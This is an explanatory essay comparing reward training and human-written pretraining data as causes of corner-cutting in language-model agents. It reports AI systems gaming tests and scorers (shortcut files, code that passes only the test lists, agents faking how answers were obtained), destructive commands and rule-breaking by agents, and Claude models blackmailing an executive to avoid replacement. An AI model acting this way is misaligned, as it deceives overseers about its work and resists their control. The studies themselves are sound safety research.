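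The program learned from the game's score and had never read about anyone exploiting a bonus scheme. Reward hacking therefore doesn't require human text, as the shared-incentive explanation predicts. OpenAI even proposed training on human examples as a remedy. Almost anyone playing the game would try to finish the race, so a program that imitated people would too.

The boat has much less in common with the clerk who presses the urgent release. The boat broke no rule it had been given, and its strategy was succeeding by the only measure it had. It also ignored the finish line, which is the opposite of completion bias. The case shows that a badly chosen score is enough to produce unwanted behaviour. It doesn't show that scores produced the habits language-model agents share with people, because those agents have learned from both scores and text.

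### Experiments that change the reward

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested whether rewards affect how readily a model gives up. They trained four small models on about 40,000 mathematics problems and told them to answer "I don't know" to any they couldn't solve. A correct answer scored 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both scored 0, so a guess could never score worse than "I don't know".

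After this training, the models refused fewer unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30 per cent of a set of unanswerable word problems before the training and 8 per cent after it. The researchers then repeated the training with a tenth of the problems made unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary fact. On those problems, only "I don't know" scored 1. The table compares the two versions of the training for the same model.

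| | Standard training | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable word problems refused | 8% | 85% |
| Unanswerable factual questions refused | 9% | 99% |
| School mathematics problems solved | 90% | 85% |
| Competition problems solved | 57% | 50% |

Both versions started from the same pretrained model, so human text can't account for the difference. The training problems were all mathematical, yet the model also learned to refuse factual questions. This is good evidence that, on single questions, models give up less often when giving up earns no reward. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise reports that teaching a model to refuse unanswerable questions is straightforward, and it found no harm to the model's other abilities.

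Results from Shi and colleagues suggest that models need many rewarded examples of giving up before they do it reliably. Making 1 per cent of the training problems unanswerable had little effect on refusals. At 10 per cent, the smallest model still refused only 4 per cent of the unanswerable word problems. The models did not simply learn how often problems are unanswerable and reason from that, as the worker in the stopping example could. A worker who knew that 1 per cent of tasks were impossible would give up after eight failures. The comparison is loose, because a model answering one question has no string of failures to learn from.

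Li and Shi trained Qwen3-4B, another small model, on multi-step tasks that it carried out by typing commands into a computer. One version of the training rewarded only the result, while the other also subtracted points for destructive commands, such as deleting files in bulk.

| | Result only | Result and penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions per task | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Useful actions per task | About 4 | About 13 |
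| Tasks solved | 12% | 10% |

The penalty reduced harmful actions by more than four-fifths without making the agent passive. The small difference in tasks solved could be due to chance, but the agent solved so few tasks under either scheme that this experiment can't show whether the penalty would reduce success on tasks the agent could usually do. On simpler customer-service and computer tasks, agents trained only on results broke a rule in nearly every run. One rule was not to repeat a request that somebody had just refused. Adding the penalty, rewards for compliance and some examples of compliance almost eliminated the violations and kept success high.

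When Li and Shi penalized agents without rewarding results, the agents solved nothing, because doing nothing was the surest way to avoid a penalty. In the same way, a clerk judged only on missing signatures could keep a perfect record by never paying anyone.

These findings show that a suitable reward can remove rule-breaking. They are weaker evidence that rewarding agents for results causes it, because an untrained agent may break the same rules out of ignorance. To find out, researchers have to compare agents before and after they are trained with rewards for results, or compare models that share the same pretraining.

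*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) made the second kind of comparison with two models from DeepSeek. The tasks involved several steps of data work or programming and offered shortcuts, such as a file that contained the answers. DeepSeek-V3, whose post-training relied mainly on example responses, took shortcuts in 0.6 per cent of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, took them in 13.9 per cent.

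If pretraining alone determined the behaviour, the two rates should be about the same. But Thaman didn't test the model before any post-training, so reinforcement learning may have raised R1-Zero's rate, or the example responses may have lowered V3's. Thaman calls the comparison observational because the models' entire post-training differed.

Other companies' models showed a similar pattern, from 0.9 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 11.8 per cent for o3, which had more reinforcement learning. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, whose post-training also included reinforcement learning, took no shortcuts on the standard tasks. Lee and colleagues also found wide differences between models. Reinforcement learning itself is therefore probably not the cause, and what it rewards or penalises is likely to matter more.

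Both Claude models took a few shortcuts on harder versions of the tasks (1.8 and 1.2 per cent). An increase this small in any one model could be chance, but the rate rose for all 13 models Thaman tested. Successful honest solutions took a median of 23 steps on the harder versions and 12 on the standard ones, while the shortcuts stayed the same. An agent trained on scores could well take more shortcuts when tasks get harder, but people with harder goals do too, so the result fits both explanations.

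### Anticipating a reward and being shaped by one

Rewards may also work differently in agents and people. The paid students in the anagram experiment expected a reward for a false tick, although they had not earned anything from earlier lies in the experiment. A trained model instead repeats actions that scored highly in training, even though they are no longer scored.

Staff lose a reason to lie as soon as their company cancels a bonus, but a model shaped by scores should keep behaving the same way after the scoring stops, until further training or new instructions change its behaviour. This limits what tests on finished models can show. *The Troy Moment* (2026) keeps an impossible task the same and varies the punishment that agents face, among other things. Such an experiment can show whether agents respond to stated consequences, but not what their training rewarded.

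The Hugging Face incident suggests that agents sometimes do both. According to OpenAI, some agents read the published paper about the security test and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer. Most already had the correct answer by cheating, but they kept working, in many cases for days, to make it look properly obtained. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include that check, so the extra work couldn't improve their scores.

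The agents' behavior changed in response to a paper they had just read, so it wasn't a fixed habit. They predicted how the scorer would judge them and acted on the prediction, as an employee does with a bonus scheme. OpenAI calls such reasoning metagaming. Training may have taught the agents to do this by rewarding attempts that correctly guessed what would score well. If so, the shared-incentive explanation becomes more plausible, because the agents and the students would have been responding to expected scores in similar ways.

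Rewarding one behaviour in training can also change behaviour that was never rewarded. Thaman cites research at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in which models that had learned reward hacking in coding tasks also behaved in ways resembling sabotage in some other tests. A developer who removes a faulty score may therefore still have to correct what the model learned from it.

### Unpaid goals and past investment

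People may also cheat to reach goals that pay nothing, although the anagram experiment provides only weak evidence of this. The shared-incentive explanation could cover such cases by counting the satisfaction of reaching a goal as a reward, but then almost anything people do on purpose could count as rewarded, and the explanation would no longer rule much out. With agents, the developer can look up what earned a score. The parallel is therefore clearest for paid targets, where researchers can identify the reward for both people and agents.

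Training rewards also don't easily explain sunk-cost effects. A finished task earns the same score however much work the agent has done. Training on results should therefore make agents reluctant to stop at any stage, but not more reluctant after they have done more work. It might still produce something like a sunk-cost effect if, during training, agents that had done more work were usually closer to success. Agents might then learn to treat a long history as a sign that the task is going well, even when it isn't.

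Neither o4-mini nor Xiao and Yu's search agents showed the responsibility effect that Staw found in students. This is consistent with agents being trained on results, but it also means agents resemble people less, so there is less for training rewards to explain. None of the training experiments described here varied how much work an agent had already done, so they can't show whether rewards could produce true escalation.

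OpenAI's response to the incident could provide more evidence. The company is expanding its use of scoring systems that cover how an agent did a task as well as whether it finished. These systems reward agents for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. If agents trained with them stop more often, that would support the view that rewards drive persistence. But OpenAI is also adding more material about safe behaviour to its pretraining data. If its next models behave better, outsiders won't know which change was responsible unless OpenAI tests the two separately.

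## Evidence that human-written training data explains the resemblance

OpenAI is adding material about safe behaviour to pretraining data. This would achieve little unless what models learned from that data affected how they behaved later. The shared-data explanation assumes that models pick up bad habits in the same way.

### How a model could learn what people do under pressure

When a text in the pretraining data is about a clerk with an unpaid invoice at twenty to four, a model will predict the next words better if it has learned what clerks in trouble tend to do. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) similarly notes that an angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one, and that a character who feels guilty makes different choices from one who feels vindicated.

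Developers can't cover every situation in post-training, and Anthropic suggests that the model fills the gaps with what it has learned about people. An agent whose tests keep failing while its budget runs out might then do what a person in that position would do, even if developers never rewarded that behavior.

Some odd behaviour fits this account well. Marks and colleagues describe a Claude model that ran a vending machine business and told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expresses panic while playing Pokémon, and seems to make worse decisions when it does. Panic doesn't help anyone win, so the model is unlikely to have learned to express it from training on a score. Marks and colleagues also cite Lu and colleagues, who found a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes the assistant from other characters.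 By this measure the assistant is close to helpful, professional human types, and the pattern exists before post-training.

In a stronger version of the account, each training example works as evidence about which character the assistant is. Suppose that after pretraining a model gives an 80 per cent chance that the assistant is a careful employee and a 20 per cent chance that it is a corner-cutter. The careful employee would use the urgent release 5 per cent of the time, and the corner-cutter 50 per cent. Training then rewards an attempt that used it:

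P(corner-cutter, given the release) = (0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 0.71

If the corner-cutter also lies in 40 per cent of its reports and the careful employee lies in 2 per cent, training raises the share of false reports from about 10 per cent to 29 per cent, even though it never rewarded a false report.

Marks and colleagues think this version is somewhat too strong for the evidence, but it could explain a surprising result. Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, and the models then expressed a wish to harm people. When other researchers changed the training prompts so that the user asked for insecure code, the wider effect disappeared. The code was essentially the same, but writing it on request no longer suggested a malicious author. A simpler explanation is that the model learned to tie the behaviour to the request, so it didn't show the behaviour elsewhere.

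### Swapping the instruction data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested whether models' biases come from pretraining or from instruction tuning. They used two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the sets of example requests and responses that developers had used to tune them. OLMo's set, Tulu-2, consists of conversations, while T5's set, Flan, consists of single questions and answers. They trained each model on each set three times, changing only the random settings between runs.

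If biases come from the instruction data, two models tuned on the same dataset should show similar biases. If they come from pretraining, OLMo should keep its own pattern of biases whichever dataset it is tuned on.

Itzhak and colleagues measured 32 biases. For 30 of them, they used paired questions from Malberg and colleagues, which Huang and colleagues also used. In one test, a manager must decide what share of equipment to allocate to a project. One version first asks whether the share should be more than 74 per cent, which tends to pull people's answers towards that number. Scores run from −1 to 1, and are positive if the model showed the human bias and negative if it leaned the other way.

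The researchers then compared the models' full sets of scores. Models with different pretraining were on average 12 per cent further apart than models with the same pretraining. The gap was 4 per cent when models were grouped by instruction data and 1 per cent when they were grouped at random (calculated from the paper's figures). Pretraining therefore mattered more than instruction data, although the groups overlapped a good deal. The same pattern appeared in six models that other developers had built from Llama 2 and Mistral.

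Escalation of commitment was one of the 32 biases, but the models barely showed it. The table gives average scores for escalation and for the framing effect, in which answers change when the same facts are worded differently.

| Pretrained model | Instruction data | Framing effect | Escalation of commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Tulu-2 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| OLMo | Flan | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| T5 | Flan | 0.11 | 0.04 |
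| T5 | Tulu-2 | 0.13 | 0.01 |

The framing scores illustrate the main result because they depend far more on the pretrained model than on the instruction data. The escalation scores are too close to zero to show where escalation would come from.

Even the framing scores should be read with caution. To save money, Itzhak and colleagues used a cheaper training method and only 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples. The publicly released version of T5, which had the full training, scored 0.44 on framing, compared with 0.11 for their version. Training on less instruction data may have left more of the original pattern in place than normal training would.

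A bias can also come from pretraining without being copied from people. T5 and OLMo both learned from human writing, but they sometimes showed opposite biases. On a test of the human tendency to judge an argument by how believable its conclusion is, the released version of T5 scored 0.50 and the released version of OLMo scored −0.32. Both scores should be positive if the models had simply absorbed that tendency. The models also differ in size and design, so differences in their training text may not explain the different scores.

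The biases weren't clearly visible straight after pretraining either. Itzhak and colleagues give before-and-after scores for three of them. Before tuning, the two models scored between −0.03 and 0.09, and afterwards every score was at least 0.13 away from zero. The researchers suggest that pretraining creates a hidden bias that tuning makes visible. But before tuning, the models got only 29 and 23 per cent of answers right on a general multiple-choice test where guessing would get 25 per cent, so they may not have understood the bias questions well enough to show a bias.

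Both models are small and old by current standards, and they answered questions instead of working as agents. Neither was trained with reinforcement learning, so the experiment compares pretraining with training on example responses. It can't show how either compares with training that rewards finished tasks.

### The "desperate" pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's study of emotion concepts examined a much newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers listed 171 words for emotions and asked the model to write short stories about characters who felt each one. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior*, the model wrote 1,000 stories per emotion. The researchers then fed the stories back into the model, recorded its internal activity, and identified the pattern typical of each emotion, which they call an emotion vector.

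To check that the patterns track more than emotional words, the researchers used messages that differed only in a number. In one example, a user has taken Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for advice. As the dose rose from 500 to 16,000 milligrams, the "afraid" pattern became stronger and the "calm" pattern weaker.

The researchers then gave Claude programming tasks that it couldn't complete honestly. In one, it had to add up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first program was correct but too slow. The "desperate" pattern was weak during this attempt, grew stronger after each failure, and peaked when Claude considered cheating. Claude noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property, and wrote a fast program that worked only for lists with that property. The pattern faded once this program passed the tests.

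This rise could have been a side effect, so the researchers changed the pattern directly, a method known as steering. If *h* is the model's activity at some point and *v* is the emotion vector, steering replaces *h* with

h + αv

A positive α strengthens the pattern and a negative α weakens it. Across a set of similar tasks, strengthening "desperate" made the model cheat more often, and strengthening "calm" made it cheat less. These opposite effects are hard to explain as general disruption of the model. Anthropic's summary of the study gives the direction of the effects but not how often the model cheated.

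When the researchers weakened "calm", the model cheated and wrote outbursts in capital letters. Strengthening "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the written reasoning stayed composed and methodical. A supervisor who reads an agent's notes for signs of panic could therefore miss this kind of cheating.

The result may also explain why Ozer and Nti found no significant effect from telling coding agents that they had failed repeatedly. Claude's "desperate" pattern rose as the model actually failed, and telling a model about earlier failures may not have the same effect. This is only a guess, because the two studies used different models and tasks.

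Anthropic reports that the emotion vectors come from pretraining and that post-training changes when they become active. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, post-training strengthened "gloomy" and "reflective" and weakened more intense emotions such as "exasperated". Anthropic also says none of this shows whether the model feels anything. According to The Decoder, critics on social media still accused the company of treating the model too much like a person. Neuroscientists may be cautious about the comparison for another reason, as Luo Lab's *How emotions affect LLMs* calls it debatable whether such computations in a language model can teach us about those in brains.

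The shared-data explanation is harder to establish for the link between desperation and cheating. A model could have learned from novels and news stories that desperate people cut corners, or it could have learned the link from rewards. During reinforcement learning, an agent's attempts to cheat would often have come after several failures, when a pattern for desperation inherited from pretraining was already active. If some of those attempts earned a high score, training would have strengthened the link between that pattern and cheating. The concept of desperation would then come from human writing, but its effect on behaviour would be a result of the rewards.

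Researchers could test this by steering the same model at several stages of training and checking whether strengthening "desperate" leads to cheating before reinforcement learning.

Another risk is that researchers who use this method to search for human emotions will find them and overlook something less familiar that matters as much. Marks and colleagues point out that patterns inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than patterns a model develops later.

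### Before and after post-training

*Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) compared the same models before and after post-training, but it measured distress rather than rule-breaking. Another AI model rated distress, defined as expressions of frustration, despair or self-criticism, from 0 to 10.

In the main test, a user kept rejecting the model's answers, often to a number puzzle with no solution. After seven rejections, more than 70 per cent of conversations with Gemma 3 27B contained a response rated 5 or higher. For models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families, the figure was below 1 per cent. Gemma's average rating rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth, much as Claude's "desperate" pattern rose with each failure.

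A model that has only been pretrained doesn't hold conversations, so Soligo and colleagues gave both versions of each model the start of a reply and let them finish it. The openings came from 20 distressed replies by Gemma, reworded to remove its style. Some ended before any emotional language and others just as it began.

Before post-training, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo produced fairly similar levels of distress. When the openings on ordinary text questions stopped at the first emotional words, 14 per cent of OLMo's continuations were highly distressed, as were 8 per cent of Gemma's and 5 per cent of Qwen's. Post-training reduced distress in OLMo's and Qwen's continuations and increased it in Gemma's. From a neutral opening to a number puzzle, 2 per cent of Gemma's continuations were highly distressed before post-training and 6 per cent were afterwards, when none of OLMo's or Qwen's were.

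This fits the idea that models pick up a tendency from human text and later training strengthens or weakens it. But it doesn't show that rewards made Gemma worse. Soligo and colleagues had no access to the details of its post-training, so the cause could equally be the example responses it learned from.

They also found that the tendency is easier to suppress than to remove. After they trained Gemma to prefer the calm reply in 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies, the share of its responses that were highly distressed fell from 35 to 0.3 per cent. But when they had the retrained model continue an extremely distressed reply from near its end, 38 per cent of the continuations were highly distressed, about the same as before any post-training.

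Distress and overstepping don't always go together. Dhoot and Shah, in *Failing to ragebait the new Gemma*, tried several ways to provoke the same frustration in Gemma 4 and failed. Yet in Lee and colleagues' experiment, a Gemma 4 model used the emergency route for an unsigned research grant. The steering experiment showed that calm language doesn't prove a "desperate" pattern is absent, but expressed distress is still a poor proxy for rule-breaking.

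Some preferences appear only after post-training. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads meant a dice problem, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to choose, and tails meant a plan to poison a city's water. Asked to continue the user's message, the model wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. It favoured its preferred task across many variations, while the version before post-training usually gave each outcome about a 50 per cent chance. Post-training had created a preference that affected the model even when it was writing the user's words, which counts against the view that models only act out characters.

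Anthropic has also examined why Claude models sometimes resorted to blackmail in a test. The model works as an email assistant and learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Anthropic considered two ways training might have accidentally encouraged the blackmail, but concluded that it happened largely because the safety training had gaps and the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

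That is the developer's diagnosis, and it concerns a threat of replacement, not an unfinished task. The model may also have fallen back on the many stories in its pretraining data about machines that refuse to be switched off, rather than on a human habit. Later training overrode this behaviour. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96 per cent of cases, and that no Claude model has done so on this test since Claude Haiku 4.5.

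### Similar reading, different behaviour

Lee and colleagues found very large differences in how often language models break rules. Nearly all language models learn from a lot of human writing, so that writing alone can't explain the differences.

Post-training may draw different characters out of the same human writing, as a defender of the training-data account can argue. But that writing contains scrupulous clerks as well as reckless ones, so almost any behaviour would match some character. The account is testable only if it predicts which character a given kind of training will bring out. For example, o4-mini didn't put more money into a failing division that it had chosen itself. A defender could say that the assistant is the sort of character who has read about sunk costs, or that the model recognised a famous experiment. Neither reply is unreasonable, but with both available it is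 hard to see what result would count against the account.

Marks and colleagues say that behaviour very unlike that of any person or fictional character would count against this view. But they explain several apparent cases, such as models that claim 9.11 is greater than 9.9, as failures of skill. In their account, the model is trying to play a competent assistant and doing it badly, as a novelist with poor arithmetic might write a mathematician who makes mistakes.

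They also describe how training might give a model a simple mechanism for choosing whichever human character earns the most reward. Suppose a model can imitate a dozen kinds of programmer, and one of them quietly edits failing tests. If edited tests earn full marks, training will favour that programmer. Every step the agent takes would look like something a person might do, including the excuse in its notes, but the agent would be imitating that programmer because doing so had scored best in training.

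The balance could also shift as companies do more reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues expect that much larger post-training could teach models new behaviour from scratch, as reinforcement learning has taught programs to play chess and Go without human games to copy. They had not noticed their account becoming less useful during 2025, but they wrote this before OpenAI's training records showed out-of-bounds attempts earning rewards.

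The most direct way to test the shared-data explanation is to change the text and keep the rest of the training the same. Marks and colleagues cite such an experiment by Tice and colleagues (2026), who added descriptions of AI systems behaving well or badly to the pretraining data. The resulting assistants behaved correspondingly better or worse, even after post-training. This is strong evidence that habits can survive from pretraining, but the added text described AI systems rather than people. Anthropic has suggested adding examples of people staying resilient and composed under pressure. If a model trained on such text left more invoices unpaid and reported why, while a model trained with the same rewards on ordinary text used the urgent release, the difference would have to come from the text.
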